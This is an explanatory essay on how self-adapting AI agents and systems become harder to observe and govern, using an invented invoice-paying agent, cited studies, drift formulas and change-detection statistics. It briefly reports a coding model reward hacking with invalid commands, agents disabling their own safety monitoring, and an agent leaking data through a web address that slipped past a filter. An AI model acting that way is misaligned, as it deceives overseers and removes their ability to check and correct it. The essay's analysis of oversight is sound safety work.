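# How runtime adaptation makes autonomous systems harder to see into and to govern

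## What runtime adaptation is

Runtime adaptation is a lasting change that a system makes to its own behaviour while in use, in response to what it encounters. A wireless sensor network may relearn which radio settings work as interference shifts. An office assistant program may save a correction and apply it the following week. Software engineers usually call this self-adaptation, machine-learning researchers call it continual or lifelong learning, and the term in recent papers on AI agents is self-evolution.

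The opposite is a frozen system, which carries nothing over from one use to the next, so its behaviour changes only when someone deliberately replaces the system. A pocket calculator is frozen, and so is a bare language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train the model, freeze its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its outputs), evaluate it and deploy it. Nothing users type afterwards changes the weights.

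In an invented example, a mid-sized company hands part of its purchasing to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to act as well as answer. The agent matches incoming invoices to orders, approves those under €500 by itself and sends the rest to a clerk. The finance department tried the agent on a few hundred old invoices, liked the results and switched it on in January. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps a file of notes that it reads every morning and can add to at any time.

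In February the agent rejects a courier's second invoice of the day as a duplicate. The clerk corrects it, explaining that this courier bills every delivery separately. The agent pays the invoice and writes itself a note that same-day invoices from this courier are not duplicates. In March another such invoice arrives, and the agent approves it without asking anyone. The agent would have rejected that invoice in January, and nobody has installed anything since then.

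### What can change, and how

The oldest of these techniques adjust the parameters of a controller. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) studies a network of 16 battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Leuven. The sensors pass their readings from one to the next by radio until they reach a gateway. A stronger signal loses fewer messages but drains the batteries faster, so a controller at the gateway keeps resetting each sensor's transmission power, on a scale from 0 to 15, and the share of messages the sensor sends along each link.

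Controllers of this sort commonly run in a loop. They monitor the system and its surroundings, analyse whether anything needs to change, plan a change and execute it. Engineers call the loop MAPE-K, after these four steps and the shared store of knowledge they draw on. Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, illustrate it with a web application that has to respond within 500 milliseconds. Its developers have given it a rule to switch off the search feature above 1,000 simultaneous users. The controller counts users, detects when the count passes 1,000, looks up the rule and turns search off.

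The response described so far is fixed, so the same crowd would trigger it again next year. Lasting change begins when the loop revises its own knowledge. Suppose that switching off search does not bring the response time down. A learning component then tries other combinations of features on the live site, at random in the simplest version. In the illustration, the sixth attempt works, with search back on, recommendations off and data logging at its minimum. From then on, the application responds to crowds differently from how its developers specified. Real users experience the failed attempts, and there can be many, since ten optional features allow 1,024 combinations. In the Leuven network, too, what lasts is what the controller has learned about which settings will meet its goals, more than any one setting.

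Changes to an AI agent can persist in more places. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. *ENGRAM* (2026) distinguishes only between updates to the weights and everything that persists outside them, such as records of experience, skills and prompts.

Ordinary memory records what happened or what somebody prefers, while self-written instructions tell the agent what to do. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) built an agent that learns at the end of each task whether it succeeded, then writes one rule of the form "when this, then that" into a store it can search later. The courier note is a rule of this type. Dynamic Cheatsheet reviews its memory after each task, keeps the entries that look useful, and changes or deletes the rest, according to *Large Language Model Agents Are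 Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026). The same paper describes ExpeL, an agent that gathers its lessons before deployment and does not add to them afterwards. An agent can therefore learn from experience without adapting at runtime.

A skill library holds procedures that the agent can run, often written as code. Voyager, an early example that Tablan and colleagues cite, builds such a library as it works. If the purchasing agent had written a small script for reconciling courier invoices, and not just a sentence about them, that script would be a skill.

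Last come the weights. A change there can alter any of the model's outputs, and it leaves no sentence for the clerk to read.

### Levels of adaptation

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues want testers to follow a system over time instead of examining one snapshot. Their paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sorts AI systems into levels by where the adaptation happens. The right-hand column applies these levels to the purchasing agent.

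| Level | Where the change sits | How long it lasts | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nowhere | – | Treats every invoice as its first |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session closes | Applies a morning correction to the rest of the batch, and has lost it by the next day |
| Storage-based | Files or databases outside the model | Until someone, or the agent, edits them | Writes the courier note and reads it every morning |
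| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts fit together | Until a later update overwrites it | Learns from the clerk's corrections through changes to its weights |

One system can combine several levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues also formalise the idea, with *z* as the system's internal state, which may include past inputs, memories and weights. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* never changes, so the same input always gives the same distribution. In an adapting system, each exchange can update *z*, so the same invoice may get a different answer in March than in January.

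They call a system frozen only if it does not adapt even within a session. Under the definition at the top, a chatbot that adjusts during a conversation and forgets everything afterward is also frozen, because it has made no lasting change. The distinction is not sharp, since an agent that works for three weeks in a single session carries a good deal forward without saving anything.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by contrast, counts only changes to the weights as continual learning. It excludes memory because a bad document is easy to delete, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from weights. The two kinds of change do differ in how hard they are to repair, but that seems a poor reason to leave memory out of the definition, since the courier's second invoice gets paid whether the change is in memory or in the weights.

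### Releases, a changing world and faults

Other things can make a system behave differently from last month, and people often use the same words for them. One is a new release. If the supplier of the purchasing agent swaps in a newer language model, behaviour may change far more than any note could change it, but somebody decided on the swap and can put a date to it. Metzger and colleagues keep the term "evolution" for modifications that humans make and "self-adaptation" for those a system makes to itself. (Papers on "self-evolving" agents use the first word for the second thing.)

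The world can also change while the system stays the same. Say the courier starts sending one monthly bill. A frozen agent would handle it as it would have in January, and might now be wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. Gheibi and Weyns give the example of a program that watches for network intrusions. A sudden burst of traffic may be an attack or ordinary weekend use, so identical data can call for different verdicts. Replaying an old input shows whether the system or the world has changed. If the old invoice gets the old answer, the change was in the world. In practice both tend to change together, because systems usually adapt in response to changes in the world.

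A malfunction changes behaviour through damage. If a disk error cuts the notes file in half, for example, the agent goes back to rejecting the courier. Adaptation, by contrast, is the system working as built, even when the outcome is unwelcome. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer, the coding model made by the company Cursor, learns from how users react to its work. The training process originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Nothing had malfunctioned, so Cursor's engineers had to change the reward.

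### Two hard cases

A chatbot that remembers a user's name has adapted, because the system made a lasting change that gives the same "hello" a different reply. This is close to the smallest adaptation possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues would class the name as factual knowledge, which matters in particular situations, and keep it separate from a system's capabilities and general tendencies. But a feature that stores names usually stores more. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory at first relied mostly on cues such as "remember that", and now also has a background process that goes through past conversations and builds a profile of the user without being asked. Such a profile changes the advice the user gets. In OpenAI's example, a request for a Singapore itinerary produces one built around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning.

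The other case is a fleet of delivery vans whose driving software is retrained overnight on the day's journeys. Each van's software stays fixed during the day and is replaced at night, which looks like a release. But the vans and the training pipeline, taken together, are changing their own behaviour in response to the road. Whether this is runtime adaptation depends on whether a person has to act. If an engineer has to review each update and decide whether to install it, the company is making frequent releases. If the pipeline collects data, trains, tests and installs without needing anyone to act, the fleet adapts at runtime. This fits with Pacchiardi and colleagues, who exclude new versions from a provider because they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation, but allow for learning that many users feed into one central model.

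Composer sits almost exactly on this border. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the result if nothing has got significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues do not say how much of the final decision falls to a person, but at four or more versions a day, any human review can hardly be very close.

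### Why operators want it, and how common it is

Gheibi and Weyns give two motives for runtime adaptation, which are to automate work that operators would otherwise do by hand and to handle uncertainties that nobody can resolve before a system is running. In AI agents, a lack of adaptation causes everyday problems. A coding assistant that isn't updated after training makes the same mistake after a hundred corrections, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, and has no information about software libraries released since then.

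Studies have measured the benefit of runtime adaptation, but their quality is uneven. Tablan and colleagues ran their agent four times through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The baseline agent had no memory but could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. An agent that learned only whether it had succeeded reached 1.6 times the baseline's success rate, and one that also received the correct solution after each failure reached 2.6 times. Because the tasks were the same each time, the experiment mostly measures whether an agent remembers lessons about cases it has already met. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. Using Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years, Feuerriegel (2026) found in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* that continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative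 to the alternatives. Those alternatives included other ways of updating a model, so the figure reflects the benefit of updating without forgetting earlier products more than the benefit of updating itself.

Storage-based adaptation is common by late 2026. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 and now designs it for hundreds of millions of users. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 memory entries, most of which the AI had started rather than the user. For business agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers memory as files that several agents can share, with a log of every change. Rakuten, a customer, credits it with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but the figure comes from a product announcement that doesn't explain how it was measured. In May 2026, Anthropic's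 *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) added a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agents' memory. Developers can inspect the changes first or let them take effect automatically. A company could therefore set up the purchasing agent today from standard parts.

In January 2026, however, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale, which changes a model's weights, was still far off for the most advanced models. That judgement now needs some qualification because of two Cursor models, Composer and the earlier Tab. Tab suggests code to programmers, and Cursor reported a cycle of one and a half to two hours for it. The judgement still seems to hold for general-purpose models. At the end of October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* said that deployed language models "remain largely static".

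The obstacles are cost and catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities as it acquires new ones. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent forgetting with periodic offline phases. The model first moves recent knowledge from fast-changing parts of the network into newly activated parameters in slower-changing parts, then practises on material it has generated. The paper calls the practice phase "dreaming", which can be confusing because OpenAI and Anthropic use the same word for processes that tidy stored memories without changing the weights.

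*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which appeared in November, describes a more radical experiment in which researchers gave a model access to its own weights and graded answers and let it work out a repair. Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, weakened that pattern, and gained 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen before. There was no training run, and the grades came from the researchers' test set, not from users.

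## What governability and visibility mean

The company still has to account for the money the purchasing agent spends, whatever the agent learns after January. Governability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system, its overseers, can know what it does, judge it, correct or stop it, undo its mistakes and establish who answers for them. The purchasing agent's overseers are the clerk, the finance manager, the supplier that built it and, once a year, the auditors.

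People can lack any one of these abilities while having the others. Suppose the courier sends one invoice twice in April and the agent pays it twice because of its February note that same-day invoices from this courier are not duplicates. Knowing means finding out that the second payment happened and that the note led to it. Judging the payment also takes a standard. Here the clerk has to know that the courier gives every delivery its own number, so two invoices with the same number are duplicates. The clerk can intervene by rewording the note, or the finance manager can switch the agent off.

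Reversal involves both restoring the agent's earlier state and undoing its effects on the world. Restoring January's notes file brings back the old behaviour, including the mistake about couriers, but someone still has to get the money back. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that monitors agents for unintended conduct, warns developers that an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions.

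Responsibility is often the hardest part to settle. The clerk gave the correction, the agent recorded it too broadly, the finance manager set the €500 limit and the supplier designed the memory. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), responsibility must match actual control and authority, so the clerk would not be responsible if they could neither read nor edit the note. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes a mandate, which is revocable authority to act on someone's behalf, from ownership, which is the power to keep the agent running or shut it down. Different parties may hold these powers. If a vendor operates an agent under a customer's mandate, the customer answers for its behaviour as long as the mandate lasts. The two positions can conflict, since the customer may be unable to see or change what the agent has learned.

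### A relation between system and overseers

The term "governability" has a longer history in fisheries research than in the study of machines. In *Interactive Governance and Governability*, Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues (2008) write that it depends on the system-to-be-governed, the governing system and the interactions between them, and complain that people too often see it only as a quality of whoever governs. A tropical fishery with hundreds of species, for example, is harder to govern than a simple one, even for the same ministry. On this account, the governability of an autonomous system would not be a feature of the machine alone. Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues add that governability changes continuously. Jentoft (2007), in *Limits of governability*, likewise describes fisheries and coastal governance as a relationship between two systems.

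The purchasing agent's notes file might likewise grow from a dozen entries in March to 900 in September, by which time nobody reads it. But governability can also fall while the agent stays the same. If the clerk retires and the replacement doesn't know about the courier's billing habits, the file is as readable as before, but nobody can tell whether the note about them is right.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, a correct picture of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination. Intervention must also be feasible, which depends on factors such as how often people must step in, how much effort it takes and the consequences of delay. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that overseers must be able to evaluate a system independently, which becomes harder the further the system's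 capabilities exceed theirs. The effect is strongest where they have to follow the system's reasoning and weaker where they can intervene from outside. Overseers may therefore still be able to stop a system long after they can no longer evaluate it.

A system can also gain abilities that its rules don't cover. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what its governance covers. In its example, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent fetches sensitive data from the database and sends it out as part of a web address, which the filter never examines. The actions available to ordinary software change only when someone updates the code, but an agent that writes its own skills can add new actions overnight while the filter stays the same.

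*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed set of tests for robots, treats governability as something that conditions can strain. Its drift tests check whether a robot stays within its limits when sensors become unreliable or delays increase, or continues as if nothing had changed. The suggested measures include how long the robot takes to detect the drift and how often it breaks policy in a degraded state. This drift is in the robot's circumstances, unlike behavioural drift, which is a change in the system's own conduct.

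### Narrower uses of the word, and its neighbours

The best-known official use of "governable" is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020), which lists five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last requires engineers to design AI that fulfils its intended function, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if it shows unintended behaviour after deployment. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems. An earlier wording, in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, specified "human or automated" disengagement,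 but the adopted text doesn't specify who or what disengages the system.

Governability in this sense is mostly about intervening. The other principles cover much of the rest: traceability helps people know what a system is doing, testing across the whole life cycle helps them judge it, and human responsibility establishes who answers for it. None of the five covers reversing what a system has already done. The switch also helps only if somebody recognises the behaviour as unintended, which is less likely if it developed through a series of corrections that everyone welcomed.

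Visibility is the part of governability that covers what overseers can learn about a system's present behaviour and its causes. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the word for information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They are partly interested in use across whole societies, where a regulator might want to know how many banks let agents make lending decisions. They distinguish visibility from explainability, which is whether one can understand why a system produced a particular output. That distinction is hard to maintain for a system that adapts, because an overseer who sees a payment but not the note that led the system to make it has missed what changed.

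Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measure. Agent identifiers let a bank or a website recognise that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one and on whose behalf. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens and can flag or block it without storing anything. Because this has to happen immediately, Chan and colleagues consider monitoring most suitable for violations of clear rules. Activity logs keep a record for later investigation, and could include updates to the weights or the way an agent manages its memory. In the case of the purchasing agent, the courier would learn from an identifier that no human approved the invoice. A monitor would catch a payment above €500, but only a log would show the note appearing in February.

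*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their activities in detail, which makes their actions in some ways more legible than those of human agents, but that the agents remain black boxes. If the log shows that the purchasing agent read forty notes before paying an invoice, the clerk still doesn't know which notes affected the decision to pay.

"Oversight" and "control" cause more confusion because many writers use them interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them by timing and level. Control is operational, applies before or while a system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place at the level of policy and governance, or after the event, and often aims to detect, repair or deter failures. The €500 limit is a control. So is the clerk's approval of larger invoices, provided the clerk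 really decides and doesn't just click through. A quarterly audit of paid invoices is oversight, and it prevents failures only once someone changes a rule because of it. Manheim and Homewood argue that preventative oversight always ultimately needs a control.

Whether a check counts as control or oversight can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In their example, a person inspects products at the end of an automated production line. A company can treat the inspector as part of the line, which makes the inspection a control, or as someone outside it who oversees the line. They regard this choice as a management decision with practical consequences, because it affects what people document and whom they expect to catch a failure.

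Governability includes both control and oversight, and adaptation can weaken both. Control needs either limits defined in advance or human judgement in real time, and limits set in January may no longer suit the agent in September. Oversight needs people who understand the system's parts, how they interact and how the whole responds to change, and that understanding may also be outdated by September. Manheim and Homewood note that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips but not for a lack of understanding. They treat accountability as an additional requirement, which oversight can make possible but does not guarantee.

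Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has a stricter version of visibility called observability. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960 as a measure of how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. A record of a car's position every second also reveals its speed, but speedometer readings alone never reveal its position, however long the record, because cars that start in different towns can produce identical readings. Engineers can use the equations that describe a system to work out whether its outputs reveal its internal state. An agent that rewrites its own instructions changes those equations as it runs, so engineers can rarely do this calculation for it. As with the speedometer, a longer log doesn't help if two different versions of the agent would have produced the same entries.

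### Total drift and observable drift

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, builds a formal account of self-modifying agents around this problem. It divides an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its defaults and refusals, a written self-description that the agent may be able to edit, its memory, and changes to the weights during use. The full state of the agent at time *t* is *x*ₜ, which is simply the list of the states of the five layers, *z*⁽¹⁾ to *z*⁽⁵⁾. (Pacchiardi and colleagues use the letters differently, with *x* for the input and *z* for the whole state.)

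At each step the agent receives a task *u*, such as an invoice, and feedback *e* from its surroundings, such as a correction from the clerk. As in Pacchiardi and colleagues' model, the task and the state set the probabilities for its action *a*, and the state may then change:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *e*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*M* stands for everything that can modify the agent while it runs. Overseers never see *x*ₜ itself. They see

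*y*ₜ = *O*(*x*ₜ)

where *O* is a projection, meaning that it keeps some of the state and discards the rest, much as a shadow keeps an object's outline and loses its depth. It may include logs, visible behaviour and whichever layers people can open and read.

Total drift between an earlier time *t*₀ and a later time *t*₁ adds up the changes in all five layers:

*D*(*t*₀, *t*₁) = α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + α₃*d*₃ + α₄*d*₄ + α₅*d*₅

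Each *d* is the distance between a layer's states at *t*₀ and *t*₁, by whatever measure suits that layer, and each α weights the layer by how much it matters to safety. Observable drift, *D*ₒ, is the distance between what overseers see, *O*(*x*), at *t*₀ and at *t*₁. In Tallam's account, the problem begins when *D* grows materially faster than *D*ₒ.

Between March and September, the purchasing agent's training, weights and self-description stay the same, so four of the five distances are zero. Only its memory changes, so total drift is α₄*d*₄. Suppose the finance manager sees only the self-description and a monthly total of payments. If that total is steady, observable drift is close to zero even as the notes file grows to 900 entries. If the manager also gets a weekly list of new notes, the projection keeps more of the state and the gap between total and observable drift narrows, although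 the list changes nothing about the agent.

This definition is useful, but it would be hard to use as a practical measure. The two drifts have no common scale, so "faster" needs a convention that Tallam doesn't supply. Computing *D* also requires access to the agent's full state, which researchers could record in an experiment but overseers lack. *D* measures change inside the agent, while behavioural drift concerns what the agent does. For example, five hundred notes about invoice formats might never alter a payment, while inserting the word "not" into one note barely changes the text but can reverse a rule. Whether *D* captures such differences depends entirely on the distances and weights chosen, and Tallam specifies neither.

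### Governance load

Tallam also scores how hard each layer is to govern. The governance load of a layer is

*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*)

*μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* is how well they can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. The constant *ε*, set at 0.05, keeps the result from growing without limit when observability is very low.

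For memory, Tallam takes *μ* = 0.70, *c* = 0.80, *r* = 0.35 and *o* = 0.55. The load is then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61. For weights, the load is 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20, or 0.90.

| Layer | Change *μ* | Effect *c* | Reversibility *r* | Observability *o* | Load *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
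| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes most often but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it and restore the old text. Weights change much less often than memory but have a higher load, because they are so hard to inspect and restore.

Tallam chose these inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, and calls the score "a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated benchmark". The ranking at the top is sensitive to these inputs. If better inspection tools raised the observability of weights from 0.15 to 0.30, their load would fall to about 0.51, below that of memory.

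Because the formula multiplies the factors, a layer that people could reverse perfectly would have a load of zero even if it were almost invisible. Yet being able to reverse a change is of little use to someone who doesn't know it has happened. The formula also scores each layer separately, but in Tallam's own small experiment, memory preserved much of a behavioural change after the self-description had returned to its original wording. The score is more useful as a list of four things to ask about a layer than as a way to compare two agents.

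### Logs without a brake, and a brake without logs

Suppose the purchasing agent logs every note and payment, and the finance manager reads the log each morning. But payments go out at 2 a.m., and under the contract only the supplier may suspend the agent, and it has three working days to respond. The manager therefore has excellent visibility into the agent but little ability to govern it. McCann makes the general point that a monitor can detect violations but can't prevent them unless it can also block actions, which would make it more than a monitor.

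McCann supports this with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside that coverage, the chance of at least one uncovered action after *n* actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. An agent that pays every invoice through the same monitored channel could act 1,000 times without leaving the monitor's coverage. The figures fit better for an agent that keeps finding new ways to do things, as one with a growing skill library might.

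An off switch may also be impractical to use. Chan and colleagues warn that stopping an agent may be difficult if it would set off cascading failures or put the user at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a company that has let its purchasing staff go may have a working off switch for its purchasing agent but no one to do the work once the agent stops.

A neural network might run the ventilation of an office building with settings that nobody can explain, while a switch on the wall can return the building to a fixed schedule. This system would pass Shanahan's test, and that may be enough for ventilation, since people notice a stuffy room within the hour and little harm is done. An off switch would help much less in a case that Chan and colleagues describe, in which an agent screens and interviews job applicants, makes the hiring decisions and then analyses how well its hires perform.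 A bias in its choices could be hard to identify and become deeply entrenched before anyone thought of switching the agent off. The value of an off switch therefore depends on how soon people can see a system's effects, even if they can never see how it works inside.

Visibility can also disappear in a single act. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, in which agents weakened internal safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission to do so.

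### What makes a loss gradual

A loss of that kind happens at an identifiable time, and investigators can look for the action that caused it. Governability is lost gradually when it declines in steps that are each too small to draw overseers' attention, and no single step explains the result. Tallam calls this process in agents compositional drift, in which "locally reasonable updates" add up to a course of behaviour that nobody authorised.

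Change is gradual in this sense when each step is too small to trigger a review, even if the steps come quickly. An agent that handles ten thousand invoices overnight could go through hundreds of small changes before the clerk arrives. If the company requires a signature for any change to the agent's permissions, raising the limit from €500 to €5,000 is a visible event. But a note that one more supplier's invoices no longer need a second look changes no permission, so it needs no signature, however many such notes accumulate.

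Overseers can also reduce their checking in steps. A clerk who finds no errors for a month may check every tenth invoice instead of every one, and later every fiftieth. Each reduction is sensible given the record so far. The agent hasn't changed, but an error the clerk would once have found the same day might now take weeks to find.

Gradual loss of governability therefore differs from behavioural drift. An agent can drift a long way and remain governable if someone understands and approves each change and can restore the previous version. It can also become less governable with hardly any drift, for instance by reorganising its notes into shorthand that the clerk can't read while still paying the same invoices correctly.

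## Why gradual change is hard to notice

A clerk who checks every approval the purchasing agent makes can still miss a slow rise in its error rate, because a small rise looks much like bad luck. Suppose that 2% of approvals were wrong in January and 4% are wrong now. In a batch of 100, the clerk should expect to find about four mistakes instead of two. But an agent whose error rate is still 2% will make four or more mistakes in about one batch out of seven, so a single bad batch is weak evidence of a change. The clerk can wait for more batches, but the company will pay more wrong invoices in the meantime.

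### Small shifts and false alarms

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, something changes at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard methods. Factories have long used the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when the latest measurement is far enough from its expected value. Because it ignores earlier measurements, it is poor at detecting small changes. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead.

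Each observation *x* adds a score to the total:

ℓ(*x*) = log(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))

Here *f*₀(*x*) is the probability of that observation before the change, and *f*₁(*x*) is its probability afterwards. A wrong approval is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it scores log 2, or +0.69, using natural logarithms. A correct approval is slightly less likely than before, 0.96 against 0.98, and scores −0.021. The total *W* cannot fall below zero:

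*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ))

When the agent makes two mistakes per 100 approvals, the mistakes add 1.39 to the total and the correct approvals subtract 2.02, so the total stays near zero. At four mistakes per 100, the total rises by about 0.79 every 100 approvals. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change.

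Xie and colleagues give a first-order rule for that wait:

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / *D*

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average score per observation after the change. It measures how much information each observation gives about the change. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, the rule uses the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.21. For a jump from 2% to 4%, *D* is 0.0079, and the rule gives a delay of about 1,160 decisions, or a little over two weeks at 500 invoices a week.

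For a shift from 2% to 2.2%, each mistake scores 0.095 and *D* drops to about 0.0001. By the rule, detection now takes about 93,000 decisions, or three and a half years, by which time the monitor would have raised nine false alarms. The shift is a tenth of the size but takes 80 times as long to detect, because for small shifts the information in each observation is roughly proportional to the square of the shift.

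The 93,000 cannot be literally right, however, because a monitor that goes off every 10,000 decisions with an unchanged agent will not take 93,000 to go off with a slightly worse one. Mathematicians have proved the rule only in the limit where false alarms become vanishingly rare, and one in 10,000 is not rare enough. The rule sets the threshold, *b*, at 9.21 because the time between false alarms grows in proportion to *e*ᵇ, but that relation, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states it, leaves out a constant factor, which is large here. When the test is designed to detect a rise to 4%, a threshold of 9.21 gives one false alarm in about 1.6 million decisions. A company that accepts one in 10,000 can set the threshold much lower and get its alarm sooner. The last column below shows the results with the lower threshold, using a refinement that treats the running total as a continuous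 random walk.

| Wrong approvals rise from 2% to | Information per decision (*D*) | Delay by the rule | Delay with the threshold corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,160 | about 400 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,160 | about 1,000 |
| 2.2% | 0.0001 | 93,000 | about 4,600 |

The corrected delays look much better, but the alarm is nearly useless for the smallest shift. A test tuned to detect a rise to 4% goes off after about 400 decisions if the rise has happened and after 10,000 if nothing has changed, so the clerk has good reason to investigate an alarm. For a rise to 2.2%, the figures are 4,600 and 10,000, so alarms come only about twice as often with the worse agent as with the unchanged one. A clerk who investigates them will often find nothing and may reasonably stop investigating.

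A more sophisticated test on the same data would not help much, because the delay has a mathematical lower bound, which CUSUM reaches as false alarms become rare. CUSUM can, however, detect changes that people cannot see. Xie and colleagues plot a noisy measurement whose average rises, at sample 500, by a tenth of its standard deviation. The change is invisible in the graph, but CUSUM flags it 60 samples later. That was a lucky run, since the rule gives a delay of 400 samples for the threshold they used. With half the threshold, the test would have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

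Changes are harder to detect at the company than the table suggests. The table counts delays in checked decisions, so if the clerk checks only every tenth approval, a delay of 400 decisions lasts 4,000 invoices. The test also requires the January error rate, which the finance department estimated by trying the agent on a few hundred old invoices. In a trial of 300, an agent with a true error rate of 2% would usually make three to nine mistakes, so the company could not tell whether it started at 2% or 2.2%. The classical theory also assumes that the error rate jumps once, suddenly. A rate that rises gradually spends its first weeks in the part of the table where an alarm is the weakest evidence of a real change.

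### Baselines that move

Because there is so little data from January, the company may prefer to compare the agent's current behavior with its recent behavior. Recent data is plentiful and already reflects new suppliers and the time of year. But a monitor that compares this week with last week will never detect a slow trend.

Suppose the rate of wrong approvals starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points every week. At 500 invoices a week, each rise adds an average of 0.25 mistakes to a weekly count that starts at about ten and varies by about three through chance alone. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one would not detect the change in the first week or the fiftieth, yet by the end of the year the rate is 4.6%. Comparing months instead of weeks widens the gap to 0.2 points, which is still small relative to the noise and stays the same all year.

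A moving baseline measures how fast the agent is drifting, so slow drift stays hard to notice even as it adds up. A fixed baseline makes the drift easier to notice because it measures the total change, which keeps growing. With January as the baseline, the agent's mistakes rise from ten a week to 23 by December, an increase large enough to detect without a sensitive test.

Rapid releases, like those of Cursor's coding model Composer, can create the same problem. If Cursor compared each version only with the one before, a loss of 0.1% per version could pass its tests every time. At four versions a day, that would add up to about 11% in a month.

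Keeping the January baseline also has a drawback, because an adapting system is supposed to change. In *Governable Individuals*, a paper about robots that keep learning, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) remark that for the operator of such a robot, drift is "what is being paid for". A monitor that compares the agent with its January baseline goes off whenever the agent learns something useful. After a few such alarms, the finance department will sensibly reset the baseline to the present, and any unwelcome drift up to that point will then count as normal.

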